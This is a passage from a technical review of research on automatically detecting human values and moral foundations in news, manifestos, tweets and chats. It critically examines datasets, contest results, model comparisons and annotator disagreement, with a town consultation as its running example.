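The examples helped, but the justifications did not. Senthilkumar and colleagues suspect the model's justifications were poor and suggest that ones written by people might work better. They picked most of the examples at random, so examples similar to the new argument might help more. The answers also depended on the prompt's wording, as they did with the models that read ethnographic interviews.

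In one test, the model also had to say whether an argument had a personal focus, a social focus or both. Given only the instruction, it almost always picked one, although most arguments had both labels. A designer could easily overlook this mistake, because precision was 0.92 even though recall was only 0.53. Giving the model examples that had both labels raised recall to 0.94.

Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 are several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of how well the models of late 2026 would do. Higher scores would also be harder to interpret, because a model that labelled the whaling argument with tolerance would lose points for a defensible reading. With an alpha below 0.5, there must be many such cases. Researchers could estimate how many by asking people to judge the disputed labels without telling them which came from the annotators and which from the model.

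For a town with its own list of values, the most useful result may be that GPT-3.5 matched BERT's score of 0.34 with a few dozen labelled arguments at most, while BERT needed 4,240. No town will label thousands of comments for energy independence and landscape preservation, but three residents could label 30 in an afternoon. They would need to label a few hundred more to check whether the model's answers were good.

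## Detecting values and their attainment in news and party manifestos

A town's newspaper reports on the power contract and the manifestos of its council parties can show what matters to the town, as consultation comments do. These texts are harder to label than short arguments because they aren't already divided into a conclusion, a stance and a reason. Researchers usually label them sentence by sentence. In the largest labelled collection, about half the sentences express no value and only 6% express more than one.

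The evidence for a label may also be in a neighbouring sentence. "We cannot let that happen again" expresses a concern for security if the previous sentence described a week without power, but it might express a concern for tradition if the previous sentence described a cancelled festival.

A text can also present a value as attained or constrained. For example, "The new battery will keep the hospital running through any power cut" presents security as attained, while "One storm could leave half the town without heating" presents it as constrained. Both writers seem to care about security, so the label does not show whether a writer is for or against a value.

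An attainment label also does not show whether a value is being fulfilled now. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) quotes the example "We need to do more to protect the environment" from the annotation guidelines. The guidelines count this as attained because it calls for action that would serve the value, although it also implies that protection falls short. An agent that counted such sentences to judge how well the town was protecting its landscape would treat calls for protection as evidence that the landscape was already protected.

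### The ValuesML corpus

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised the ValuesML collection between May 2023 and April 2024. It contains 2,648 texts, with 74,231 sentences in nine languages (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026, *ValuesML*). The texts are 2,354 news articles and 294 excerpts from the manifestos of 70 parties.

Software first drew several hundred articles per language, mostly on subjects such as immigration, energy and health. A team leader for each language then chose up to 300 that seemed likely to express values. Earlier research had found identifiable values in only about a third of texts, and the organisers did not want experts to spend time on market reports and sports results. Because the articles are not a random sample of the news, an ordinary newspaper would have a lower share of sentences with values, and a detector tuned on ValuesML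 would probably assign too many labels to it.

More than 70 values researchers labelled the texts, 66 as annotators and 21 as curators, with 15 doing both jobs. Before they started, the annotators studied a guide to Schwartz's theory, practised on flashcards at four levels of difficulty, and all labelled the same political speech. They then labelled each text in three steps.

1. They highlighted any passage that expressed a value, usually no longer than a sentence.
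2. They chose from Schwartz's 19 values, preferring the one that the passage expressed most directly.
3. They marked the value as attained, constrained or undecided.

Two annotators read 82% of the texts, and a single annotator read 12%. If two annotators highlighted the same passage and gave it the same labels, those labels were kept. Otherwise, a curator consulted the guidelines and earlier decisions, then chose a label, moved the boundaries of the passage or discarded it. According to one passage, relaxing a test would put more qualified drivers behind the wheel and get children to school safely. One annotator labeled this as concern for other people's welfare, and another labeled it as the security of society. Either label is defensible, but the curator would normally have kept only one.

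| Language | Texts | Sentences | Sentences with a value | Alpha, ten basic values | Alpha, 19 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 260 | 6,919 | 64.1% | 0.495 | 0.473 |
| Dutch | 323 | 10,982 | 36.6% | 0.411 | 0.380 |
| English | 408 | 10,305 | 30.6% | 0.409 | 0.371 |
| French | 219 | 4,650 | 30.4% | 0.685 | 0.656 |
| German | 261 | 9,183 | 53.3% | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Greek | 328 | 7,349 | 61.5% | 0.696 | 0.680 |
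| Hebrew | 250 | 7,331 | 85.9% | 0.557 | 0.533 |
| Italian | 276 | 6,379 | 63.2% | 0.610 | 0.609 |
| Turkish | 323 | 11,133 | 47.3% | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| All | 2,648 | 74,231 | 51.2% | 0.546 | 0.486 |

Before curation, overall agreement was 0.546 on the ten basic values and 0.486 on the 19 values that programs have to distinguish. On the 19 values, only the Greek group reached Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667. Trained experts agreed about as well on these 19 values as crowd workers had on the 54 values in the first collection of short arguments.

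Even these figures leave out cases where one annotator saw a value and the other saw nothing. Scharfbillig and colleagues compared only passages that both annotators had highlighted, with at least half their words in common. The Hebrew group found values in 86% of its sentences and the French group in 30%. News coverage differs between countries, but the size of the gap suggests that the groups also had different ideas of what counts as expressing a value.

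Curation probably made the labels more consistent, but the alphas don't measure the improvement. The organisers could measure it by having two curators settle the same disagreements independently.

The values are also unevenly distributed. Societal security appears in 8.6% of sentences and humility in 0.2%. The test set has 1,151 sentences about societal security but only 31 about humility, too few for a reliable score.

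### Do the labels measure values?

Scharfbillig and colleagues checked whether values that Schwartz's theory treats as compatible tend to appear in the same sentence. They divided how often two values appeared together by how often they would by chance. The ratio was 1.42 for hedonism and stimulation, which are neighbours on Schwartz's circle of values, and 0.26 for conformity and achievement. The highest ratio, 2.41, was for hedonism and tradition. The theory does not predict this, but many of these sentences were about festivals and national celebrations.

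They conclude that the pattern broadly fits the theory, but some of their own ratios do not. Conformity appears with tradition, its neighbour, at a ratio of only 0.33, and with self-direction, its opposite, at 0.64. This may be because annotators were told to prefer one dominant value. When two neighbouring values both seem to fit a sentence, they are often alternative interpretations of it, and the annotator has to pick one. The labels could still be right, but then co-occurrence is a poor way to check them.

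A second test compared parties. As a political scientist would expect, liberal manifestos had the most self-direction and achievement, ecological ones the most concern for nature, and conservative ones the most tradition. However, the figures come from a program trained on the corpus, so they are only indirect evidence about the human labels. More reassuringly, the annotators' own value priorities were only weakly and unsystematically linked to the labels they gave.

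### The 2024 contest

*Overview of Touché 2024* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of ValueEval'24, the successor to the 2023 contest on short arguments. Nine teams took part. In the first subtask, a program had to find which of the 19 values each sentence referred to. In the second, it had to decide whether the sentence presented each of those values as attained or constrained. The organisers supplied the original texts and machine translations of all of them into English. They used 60% of the sentences for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing, and kept all sentences from the same text in the same part.

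| System | Texts used | Values, official score | Values, mean of the 19 scores | Attainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierocles of Alexandria | Originals | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Arthur Schopenhauer | Originals | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| Philo of Alexandria | English | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| SCaLAR NITK | English | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Edward Said | English | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Eric Fromm (GPT-4o, no training) | English | 0.25 | 0.23 | – |
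| BERT baseline | English | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| Adam Smith (2023 winner, not retrained) | English | 0.20 | 0.18 | – |
| Random baseline | English | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.52 |

The table has two columns for values because the official scores differ from the averages of the 19 published scores for individual values. The organisers may have averaged precision and recall before calculating the official scores, as they did in 2023. Later studies average the scores for individual values, so the plain averages are better for comparison with them.

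These scores are lower than the winning score of 0.56 in 2023, but the baseline is lower too. Each value applies to about 3% of the sentences on average, so a program that assigned every value to every sentence would score about 0.06. The same approach scored 0.26 on the 2023 arguments.

The result for Adam Smith is more worrying because this system had easily beaten BERT on short arguments but, without retraining, did worse on news and manifestos than a BERT trained on those texts. A council that wants to analyse its newspaper should not rely on a detector's score on another kind of text to judge how well it will work.

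As in 2023, rarity explains only part of why some values were harder to detect. Hierocles scored 0.63 for protecting nature, which appears in 2.1% of sentences, but 0.49 for societal security, which is four times as common. It scored 0.46 for tradition and 0.15 for independent thought, although the two are almost equally rare. It scored zero for humility. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the best score for that value, 0.15, using only the descriptions from the annotators' guide. The training data contain just 107 sentences about humility, so a model has an advantage if its earlier training covered the word.

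#### How Hierocles of Alexandria won

Of the teams that described their methods, only the winning team used the order of the sentences. Its program read each sentence together with the two before it, along with special markers that showed which values those two expressed. The markers came from human labels during training but from the program's own predictions during the test, so a mistake in one sentence could affect the next two.

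The team's best model was a large version of XLM-RoBERTa, a transformer trained on text in many languages, with a separate threshold for assigning each value. The team also built a version with a separate output layer for each language, so that the model could assign labels differently in each language while sharing its other layers across all of them.

The contest results do not show how much the sentence order or the use of several languages contributed. The Arthur Schopenhauer team also used the original texts but read each sentence alone, and still scored well above the teams that used English translations. This suggests that the original languages helped more than the context. But both leading teams used larger models than Philo of Alexandria, so model size could explain some of their lead.

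#### Deciding between attained and constrained

Attainment is the easier subtask because there are only two answers, attained or constrained. The team Philo of Alexandria fine-tuned DeBERTa on pairs of a sentence and a value. For the sentence about a storm and the value "security", the correct output is "constrained". The best systems scored 0.83, only slightly above the BERT baseline's 0.81.

The organisers tested programs only on values that the human labels contained, so these scores don't measure how well a program finds values by itself. If a detector working alone found half the relevant sentences and judged attainment correctly in 83% of those, it would give a fully correct answer for about two in five relevant sentences.

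### Reading more of the document

Víctor Yeste, a member of the Philo of Alexandria team, and Paolo Rosso published three studies of the same corpus in 2026, all using the English translations and ignoring attainment. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, they also gave a DeBERTa model the two previous sentences and their predicted values, much as Hierocles had done. The score rose only from 0.311 to 0.318. They trained each model once, so chance could explain a difference that small.

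Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, tested context more thoroughly. They gave their models either the sentence alone, the sentence with up to two sentences on each side, or the document. For the DeBERTa models, the document input included as much of the surrounding text as fitted within a fixed limit, with markers around the sentence to be labelled. They trained each DeBERTa model three times and averaged the scores. They also gave the same inputs to three general language models not trained on the task.

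In a further condition, the programs also received short passages about the values. Yeste and Rosso wrote 58 of these, which defined the 19 values, gave advice on labelling them or contrasted neighbouring ones. For each input text, software picked the two passages whose vectors were most similar to its own and added them to the text.

| Model | Sentence | Window | Document | Document and two passages |
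|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, base size | 0.260 | 0.280 | 0.285 | 0.314 |
| DeBERTa, large | 0.242 | 0.207 | 0.280 | 0.294 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 0.198 | 0.194 | 0.181 | 0.202 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.215 | 0.193 | 0.171 | 0.194 |
| Mistral Large, 123 billion | 0.208 | 0.216 | 0.202 | 0.220 |

Including the document improved the results of both DeBERTa models, especially for hedonism, tradition and face (concern for one's public image). These values often depend on the situation a sentence refers to. The untrained language models did slightly worse with the document than with the sentence alone, perhaps because they assigned values from elsewhere in the text to the sentence.

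Individual predictions changed much more than the average scores did. When the smaller DeBERTa was given the document instead of the sentence, its set of labels changed for 53% of sentences. Of these, 25% became exactly right, 18% became wrong and the rest stayed wrong. A designer who wanted to show residents the sentences behind an agent's conclusion would get a very different selection from each version, even though the two versions' overall scores differ by only 0.025.

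The added passages improved the average score of every model in every condition. To find out why, Yeste and Rosso replaced the two chosen passages with two random ones from the same 58. Random passages did not improve Gemma's score when it was given the document, so its improvement depended on passages that suited the text. DeBERTa, retrained with random passages, scored 0.311, almost as much as the 0.314 it reached with chosen ones. It apparently learned what the values mean from the repeated use of the 58 passages in training.

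Added text can correct a program's prediction or mislead it. In one article, a minister argued that immigration was needed to maintain living standards. The annotators labelled this statement as societal security. DeBERTa first predicted caring for others, but gave the right label after reading the document and two passages on security. In the same article, a commissioner admitted that the authorities must deal better with irregular arrivals. The right label was following rules, but with the added text, the program also predicted security.

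These results don't show that context would improve the best available detector. A DeBERTa model that read single sentences scored 0.311 in the first study and 0.260 in this one on the same test sentences, though the studies used different versions of DeBERTa and different thresholds. This difference of 0.05 is twice the gain from reading the document, and the best result with both document and passages only just matches the simpler model from the first study.

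### Filtering sentences before labelling them

Since half the sentences express no value, it seems sensible to remove those before looking for specific values in the rest. Yeste and Rosso trained a separate DeBERTa model to decide whether a sentence expresses any value. It reached an F1-score of 0.74, from which they conclude that programs can detect the presence of values reliably. But that is only modestly higher than the 0.67 a program would score by answering yes to every sentence, because 51% of the test sentences express a value.

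Using the filter as a first stage made little difference. The best system with the filter scored 0.313 on the 19 values, and the plain model scored 0.311. A model without the filter that also received counts of words from psychological categories scored 0.320. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.30 helped the plain model far more than the filter did, raising its score from 0.281 to 0.311 without extra computation.

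Schwartz's theory suggests a more refined filter, in which a program first decides which broad group of values a sentence belongs to, then chooses only among the values in that group. Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested this in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, using eight overlapping groups that form four opposing pairs. Two pairs are the broad oppositions of Schwartz's circle. The third contrasts personally focused values with socially focused ones, and the fourth contrasts growth values, such as self-direction and benevolence, with self-protection values, such as power and security.

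| Pair of groups | Share of test sentences | F1, labelling everything | F1, best model without a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth / self-protection | 25% / 35% | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Social focus / personal focus | 28% / 27% | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Self-transcendence / self-enhancement | 12% / 18% | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Openness to change / conservation | 8% / 20% | 0.24 | 0.42 |

The third column follows from how common each group is. Yeste and Rosso call growth against self-protection the easiest pair and openness against conservation the hardest. But compared with labelling everything, the programs improved most on self-transcendence and self-enhancement and least on growth and self-protection, which score high in large part because those values occur often.

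#### Why hard gates hurt

The filter that they tested is a hard gate. It multiplies a value's score by 1 if the score of its group reaches a threshold, and by 0 otherwise:

new score = old score × (1 if group score ≥ group threshold, otherwise 0)

Suppose a program gives the sentence "Leave the hills as they are" a score of 0.35 for protecting nature, and the threshold is 0.25. The program correctly assigns the label unless it uses a gate, which first checks the score for self-transcendence, the group that contains nature. If that score is 0.45 and the group's threshold is 0.50, the gate sets the nature score to 0 and the program doesn't assign the correct label.

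A hard gate can only remove labels, so it helps only if it removes enough wrong labels to make up for the right ones it loses. That is difficult when both stages use the same short sentence, because a sentence that is hard to classify for nature is often hard to classify for the group as well. Each added stage also loses more correct labels. If a program first checks for any value, then for a group, then for a specific value, and each stage keeps 80% of the correct labels that reach it, only 51% remain at the end.

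Models without a gate did significantly better on the values in the growth, self-protection and personal-focus groups, and Yeste and Rosso found no reliable gain from gating overall. They did not test softer methods, in which a low group score would make a value less likely without ruling it out, so the theory may still be useful in that form.

The experiments also show how a developer could wrongly conclude that a filter helps. On the tuning data, the score for growth and self-protection rose from 0.58 to 0.77 when Yeste and Rosso counted only the sentences that had passed the filter for any value. On the full test set, the filtered and unfiltered systems both scored 0.58. The higher score excluded every sentence that the filter had wrongly rejected, and the remaining sentences were easier to label.

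### Prompted and fine-tuned language models

In the studies by Yeste and Rosso, DeBERTa models trained on the corpus beat much larger general language models. The largest comparison tested language models of 12 to 123 billion parameters without training them. The best of these scored 0.241, compared with 0.314 for the smaller DeBERTa. Bigger language models were not consistently better than smaller ones.

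Examples and training helped the language models less than one might expect. Yeste and Rosso tested Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with 20 labelled examples in the prompt, and it scored 0.233. Adding the filter for any value raised this to 0.238. They also fine-tuned Gemma on the training sentences with QLoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. That version scored 0.236. Combining the fine-tuned model with the filtered one gave 0.277, well below the 0.332 from an ensemble that averaged the scores of three DeBERTa models.

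These language models date from 2024 and early 2025, and most are small, so the results do not show what the leading models of late 2026 could do. The comparison also favours DeBERTa because it was trained on 44,758 sentences labelled by the same teams that labelled the test set, so it could learn their habit of choosing one dominant value. Yeste and Rosso found that many errors were confusions between neighbouring values, such as caring for people close to oneself and concern for everyone, and that the program's answer was often defensible. A language model that has seen only definitions has no basis for predicting which of two reasonable labels the annotators preferred.

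A town has no such training data, so the more relevant comparison for it is between GPT-4o, which received only descriptions of the values, and the detector Adam Smith, which had learned from thousands of short arguments. GPT-4o did better on news and manifestos, averaging 0.23 compared with 0.18. For a new kind of text, a designer would probably do better to start with a current language model and a clear description of each value than with a detector trained on another kind of text.

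The score of 0.332 is the best in these studies for the English translations, but it is below the 0.36 that Hierocles of Alexandria averaged on the original texts in 2024. Yeste and Rosso limited that study to models that run on one ordinary graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, so a larger model might close the gap.

An average of 0.36 is also hard to judge without a human score for comparison. Researchers could get one by asking trained experts to label test documents they had not seen before, then scoring the experts' labels against the curated labels in the same way.

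## What value detectors learn and whether it matches what people say they value

Unlike the studies of news and manifestos, *Acquiring Background Knowledge to Improve Moral Value Prediction* (2017), which uses tweets, reports a human score to compare its program with. An extra coder with minimal training labelled 300 tweets. The coder's average F1-score against the reference labels was 0.71 over six moral categories, and the program's was 0.68.

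A detector's score is not enough to show that the program can replace the coder. Suppose the council has a detector that scores 0.70 on residents' comments about housing. It may still do poorly on comments about energy, and it may have learned only which words tend to appear with the label "independence", not what residents mean by it. Even a detector that found every mention of independence could mislead the council about what residents want, because residents who mention a value do not necessarily rank it highly.

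### Moving a detector to a new topic

Much of the evidence on new topics uses moral foundations theory instead of Schwartz's list. This theory divides morality into five pairs of a virtue and a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. One collection has 35,108 tweets on seven topics: Black Lives Matter, All Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests, the MeToo movement, the 2016 US presidential election, Hurricane Sandy and hate speech. At least three people labelled each tweet with the ten virtues and vices or as non-moral, and a label counts if at least half of them chose it.

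In *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values*, Liscio, Dondera and colleagues (2022) treated each of seven topics in turn as the new one. They trained BERT in four ways and tested every version on unseen tweets from the new topic and the other six. The table shows averages over the seven rounds.

| Training | New topic, micro-average | New topic, macro-average | Other six topics, macro-average |
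|---|---|---|---|
| Other six topics only | 0.648 | 0.451 | 0.661 |
| New topic only | 0.731 | 0.467 | 0.307 |
| Other six topics, then the new one | 0.742 | 0.542 | 0.549 |
| All seven topics together | 0.735 | 0.533 | 0.662 |
| None (every tweet labelled non-moral) | 0.460 | 0.056 | 0.059 |

Without any training on the new topic, the classifier's macro-average was almost as high as that of a classifier trained on that topic alone, probably because six topics together contain more examples of the rare categories than one does. After further training on 10% of the new topic's tweets, or about 500, it matched a classifier trained from scratch on 90% of them.

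The further training made the classifier worse at the topics it had learned first. Its macro-average on those topics fell from 0.661 to 0.549, and it more often missed the moral content of a tweet altogether. A council that retrains its housing detector on energy comments should keep the old version for housing, or train a new one on housing and energy comments together.

The averages also obscure poor performance on hate speech, where very few tweets had a moral label. A classifier trained on that topic had a micro-average of 0.922 and a macro-average of 0.090. Labelling every tweet non-moral gives 0.922 and 0.087, so the classifier had learned almost nothing about the ten categories.

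Detectors of Schwartz's values have similar trouble with new material, as the 2023 contest showed with religious texts and news. Van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2023), in *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?*, trained BERT on the 2022 collection of short arguments. It scored 0.76 on other arguments from the collection but only 0.46 on ValueNet, a set of short scenarios about moral decisions. Assigning every value to every scenario would have scored 0.40. A BERT trained on the scenarios scored 0.57 on the arguments, less than the 0.64 from searching them for words from a dictionary of value terms.

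These drops may come from differences in labelling rather than in how people express values in the two kinds of text. *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning* (2023) notes that collections also differ in who labelled them and what instructions the annotators followed. A program may recognise a value correctly and still be marked wrong because the new annotators followed a different rule.

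To help a classifier trained on one social movement work on another, Huang, Wormley and Cohen (2022), in *Learning to Adapt Domain Shifts of Moral Values via Instance Weighting*, changed how much each training example counts. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MoVa*, assembled 16 labelled datasets based on four theories and found that prompting a language model worked better than fine-tuned classifiers across several subjects and theories. They recommend asking the model to score all the values in one prompt. For a town with no labelled comments of its own, the prompting result is more relevant than the success of fine-tuned models on news and manifestos.

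The 500-tweet result is also less helpful to the town than it looks. Liscio and colleagues could train first on data from the six other topics because all seven topics used the same ten categories. Nobody has a large collection of text labelled for energy independence and landscape preservation, so the town would have nothing to train on first.

### Which words a classifier relies on

A detector can give the right label for a poor reason. If most residents who wrote about the landscape also named the village under the ridge, a classifier could learn to treat the village's name as a sign of landscape preservation. It would score well on comments like these but mislabel a complaint about heating bills that named the village.

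*What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?* (Liscio, Araque and colleagues, 2023) introduces Tomea, a method that shows which words a classifier relies on and how they differ between topics. Tomea uses SHAP, which divides a prediction among the words of a text.

1. For each tweet, SHAP removes words in different combinations and measures how much each word raises or lowers the score for a category. If a tweet scores 0.80 for betrayal with the word "treason" and 0.30 without it, the word has contributed about 0.50.
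2. Tomea adds up each word's contributions over all the tweets on a topic and merges different forms of the same word.
3. It converts these sums into standard deviations from the average word, which makes the lists for different topics comparable.
4. For each category, it measures how far apart two topics are by comparing the figures for the words they share.

"Treason" scored 24.6 for betrayal in the Black Lives Matter tweets but only 2.6 in the All Lives Matter tweets. Liscio and colleagues present it as a word whose moral effect depends on the topic. But only 40 All Lives Matter tweets are labelled as betrayal, compared with 169 Black Lives Matter tweets, and because Tomea adds up contributions, a word also scores higher simply by appearing more often. The classifier relied on "treason" more in the Black Lives Matter set, but the scores alone don't show that the word meant something different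 there.

The word lists for subversion are better evidence of a change in meaning. "Overthrow" and "mayhem" scored high in the All Lives Matter tweets, while "encourage" and "defiance" did in the Black Lives Matter tweets. Liscio and colleagues suggest that people condemned subversion in the first setting and encouraged it in the second. Similarly, "independence" may mean freedom from foreign gas in a comment about energy, but living at home without help in a comment about care for older people.

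Tomea's distances between topics were checked against the judgements of 159 crowd workers, who looked at the ten most influential words for a category in three topics and chose the two topics that were more alike. Their answers had a correlation of 0.40 with Tomea's distances, ranging from 0.74 for fairness to −0.05 for purity. The workers saw only the words that Tomea had extracted, so this tests whether the distances summarise the word lists well, not whether the classifier captured the meaning of the tweets.

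Liscio and colleagues also found that a classifier tuned to one topic did worse on more distant topics, with a correlation of −0.79 between distance and F1-score. This could help a designer choose which existing detector to adapt. However, each classifier had trained on the other six topics before it was tuned to the seventh. The scores therefore measure how much each classifier retained from that earlier training, and a detector might behave differently on a topic it had never been trained on.

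Calculating the distance also requires a classifier trained on labelled texts from the new topic. A council that had such labels could test the old detector on them instead. The word lists would be more useful, because residents could check them for mistakes such as the village's name.

### Comparing text with questionnaires and behaviour

Even a perfect detector would find only the values a text refers to. A resident who cares most about the view may write about costs instead, to persuade councillors who care about costs. Researchers test whether text reveals what people value by comparing it with questionnaire answers or behaviour.

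In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) asked 767 people to write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives and for another six about everything they had done in the past week. Participants also completed the Schwartz Value Survey. Software grouped words that often occurred together into 16 value themes, such as faith, honesty and work, and 27 behaviour themes, such as chores and family care. A person's score for a theme was the share of their words that belonged to it.

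The value themes were related to the survey scores in sensible ways. People who wrote about religion, for example, tended to score higher on tradition and lower on self-direction. But most of the relationships were weak or absent. Boyd and colleagues counted any correlation of at least 0.1 as a link, and by that standard the survey predicted 6 of the 27 behaviour themes, while the value themes predicted 14.

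Boyd and colleagues repeated the analysis on status updates from 130,828 Facebook users, of whom 1,260 had taken the survey. The survey scores matched the value themes even less closely than before, and the value themes again had more links with behaviour than the survey scores did. They conclude that questionnaires alone are inadequate for measuring values and that free writing is more promising.

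Their behaviour measure favours free writing, though, because it is also based on writing. On Facebook, words such as "God" and "Bible" counted towards a value, while "Jesus" and "worship" counted towards a behaviour. Someone who often posts about religion will use both sets of words, so the link may reflect one interest measured twice. This is less of a problem in the first study because people wrote about their values and their week separately. Their accounts of the week also agreed strongly with their answers to fixed questions about recent behaviour.

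Short texts are another problem because a few words can produce a high score. Boyd and colleagues describe one participant whose guiding principles were, in their view, clearer from the text than from the survey. This participant scored 4.76% for work, compared with an average of 1.10%. The participant's scores are all multiples of 1.19%, which implies a text of 84 words, so the high score for work came from four words. Most comments in a consultation are shorter than 84 words.

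#### Value profiles from Reddit

Van der Meer and colleagues had much more text for each person. They ran their value detector on 11.4 million comments from about 19,000 Reddit users. Each user's value profile was the share of their value mentions that went to each of Schwartz's ten values. This assumes that people mention a value more often if it matters more to them.

If the profiles capture people's values, users who disagree should have less similar profiles than users who agree. Van der Meer and colleagues ran 100 tests of this prediction with different topics, similarity measures and minimum amounts of text. Only six clearly supported it, five of them in discussions of Black Lives Matter. In most tests, the evidence favoured no difference.

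They then asked 26 people to complete a value questionnaire and say whether they agreed with 22 Reddit posts, and compared their answers with the estimated profiles of the posts' authors. Most of these results were inconclusive. The study did not compare anyone's questionnaire with their own comments, so it cannot show how accurate the profiles were.

Stimulation, the value of excitement and novelty, was one of the two most common values in all five political communities, including those on Brexit and climate change, which suggests that the detector was partly at fault. It may have labelled heated language as a love of excitement. The detector had scored 0.79 on test texts in which all ten values were equally common, but that score is weak evidence of how often it would overuse one label on Reddit.

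#### Language models that fill in the questionnaire

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) directly compared the values a language model inferred from people's chats with the values those people reported. Twenty people, all in their twenties, chatted with an AI companion about their daily lives over an average of 24 days, sending about 159 messages each. The chatbot's instructions did not mention values. A language model then used each person's chats to answer the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire as that person would, and the participants also completed it themselves.

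The two sets of answers had a correlation of about 0.58 at the level of values. The ratings were identical 30.1% of the time and within one point of each other 63.6% of the time. Two ratings picked at random from the six-point scale would be identical 17% of the time and within one point of each other 44% of the time.

Part of the overall correlation may come from priorities that most people share. People usually rate benevolence above power, so a program that gave everyone the same average profile would also correlate positively with their answers. A more informative test is whether the model could identify which participants cared more about a particular value. Yun and colleagues measured this with a form of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. The highest scores were 0.48 for humility and 0.41 for achievement. The model tended to overestimate self-direction and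 underestimate tradition.

When the participants saw both profiles without knowing which was which, 15 preferred the one from their own answers and 5 preferred the model's. Their interviews illustrate three reasons why value profiles from text and questionnaires may differ.

- *The detector may be wrong.* One participant had rated national security 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because the subject had never come up. It had treated silence as a lack of concern. When the participant read the model's explanation, he began to doubt his own answer.
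- *The questionnaire may be wrong.* Another participant admitted to having misread some of the questions. A third thought that Korean respondents, including herself, tend to choose answers in the middle of the scale.
- *The two may measure different things.* One woman had rated caring for nature 5, and the model gave it 2. She said that she did care about nature but was not doing much for it. Her answer may have described an ideal, while the chats reflected her daily life.

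Random error in either measure also weakens a correlation. If the errors are unrelated,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of text score × reliability of questionnaire score)

Reliability is how consistent a measure is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.72 and the scores from short comments have a reliability of 0.50. Even if both measured the same thing, their correlation would be only 0.60. An observed correlation of 0.30 would then correspond to a true correlation of 0.50.

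A council could use this formula to find out why its own results disagree. To check how consistent each measure is, it could score two halves of each resident's comments separately and repeat the questionnaire after a few weeks. If both measures are consistent but still disagree, they probably measure different things or one has a steady bias, such as treating silence as a lack of concern. Asking residents about the largest differences would help the council tell which.

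Simulated people are no substitute for real ones when testing whether detected values match what people say they value. *EAVIT* (2025) had a language model write opinions on 20 topics as simulated people based on real World Values Survey answers, and reports that the values detected in those opinions were highly consistent with the survey answers. But a simulated person has only the values in its instructions. The main reasons to doubt a detector's scores are that real people misread questions, avoid certain subjects and say things they don't act on.

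### When readers disagree about a label

All these detectors depend on labels that people often disagree about. Even the trained experts who labeled ValuesML disagreed. Most researchers treat such disagreement as error. They take a majority vote, give more weight to reliable annotators or let a curator decide, because they assume each text has one correct label that careful annotators would find.

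Others, known as perspectivists, argue that readers can legitimately differ. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, give the example of an argument that a multi-party system would bring fresh ideas into politics. One annotator linked it to universalism, perhaps because such a system gives everyone an equal chance. Another chose achievement and personal security, perhaps because the system could solve problems better. Neither is obviously wrong, and a majority vote would discard one of the readings.

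A majority vote can even produce a label that nobody chose. In the Twitter collection, tweets without a majority label count as non-moral. If four people label a tweet as care, harm, fairness and loyalty, respectively, all four have seen something moral in it, but the tweet still counts as non-moral, and a classifier that predicts "care" is marked wrong.

Liscio and colleagues found that at least one annotator had agreed with about 60% of a classifier's supposed mistakes on a new topic, and with about 80% when the classifier had trained on that topic. They conclude that most of the mistakes are not severe. However, when several annotators have chosen different labels, even a random guess has a good chance of matching one of them, so the percentages would be more informative alongside the figure for random guesses.

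#### Is the disagreement error?

A program should be able to learn to predict which label each annotator will choose if their disagreements come from stable ways of reading, but not if they come from careless slips. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Whose Values?* with 1,079 Americans, who each rated the values expressed in 30 posts from X. In one example, everyone agreed that a post saying not all disabilities are visible expressed concern for others and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

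A standard GPT model agreed with individual raters less than the raters agreed with each other. Epstein and colleagues then fine-tuned a language model and adapted its predictions to each person using a few of that person's ratings. The correlation between these predictions and a person's ratings was 66% higher than the correlation between two people's ratings, and 28% higher than the correlation between a person's ratings and the consensus.

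This is good evidence that some of the disagreement is stable. But the personal ratings may not explain all of the improvement over the consensus. Only about six people rated each post, and a program trained on thousands of ratings may estimate the average reader's view better than they can. A stable difference may also come from a labelling habit, such as using "humility" freely, rather than a different understanding of the post.

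Results from Russian texts fit the error view better. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) had twelve annotators choose the most prominent of Schwartz's ten values in 1,000 short texts, with two annotators per text. The two chose the same value 62.4% of the time (kappa = 0.582). Two language models had together selected a reference label for each text, and individual annotators matched it 78.1% of the time.

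The annotators' disagreements with the reference labels show no sign of clustering in particular texts, though they would cluster if some texts were ambiguous and the rest clear. If the disagreements were spread evenly and the annotators worked independently, both would match the label in 0.781 × 0.781, or 61.0%, of the texts. The actual figure was 61.1%. This suggests that the disagreements come from slips or personal habits rather than from a group of texts with two good readings. But the two models had to agree on each reference label, which may have kept the most ambiguous texts out of the collection.

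A more direct test would be to have the same annotators label the same texts again a month later. If they contradict their own earlier labels as often as they contradict each other, the disagreement between them is mostly error, but if they repeat their labels, it reflects differences in how they read the texts.

#### Finding the disputed texts

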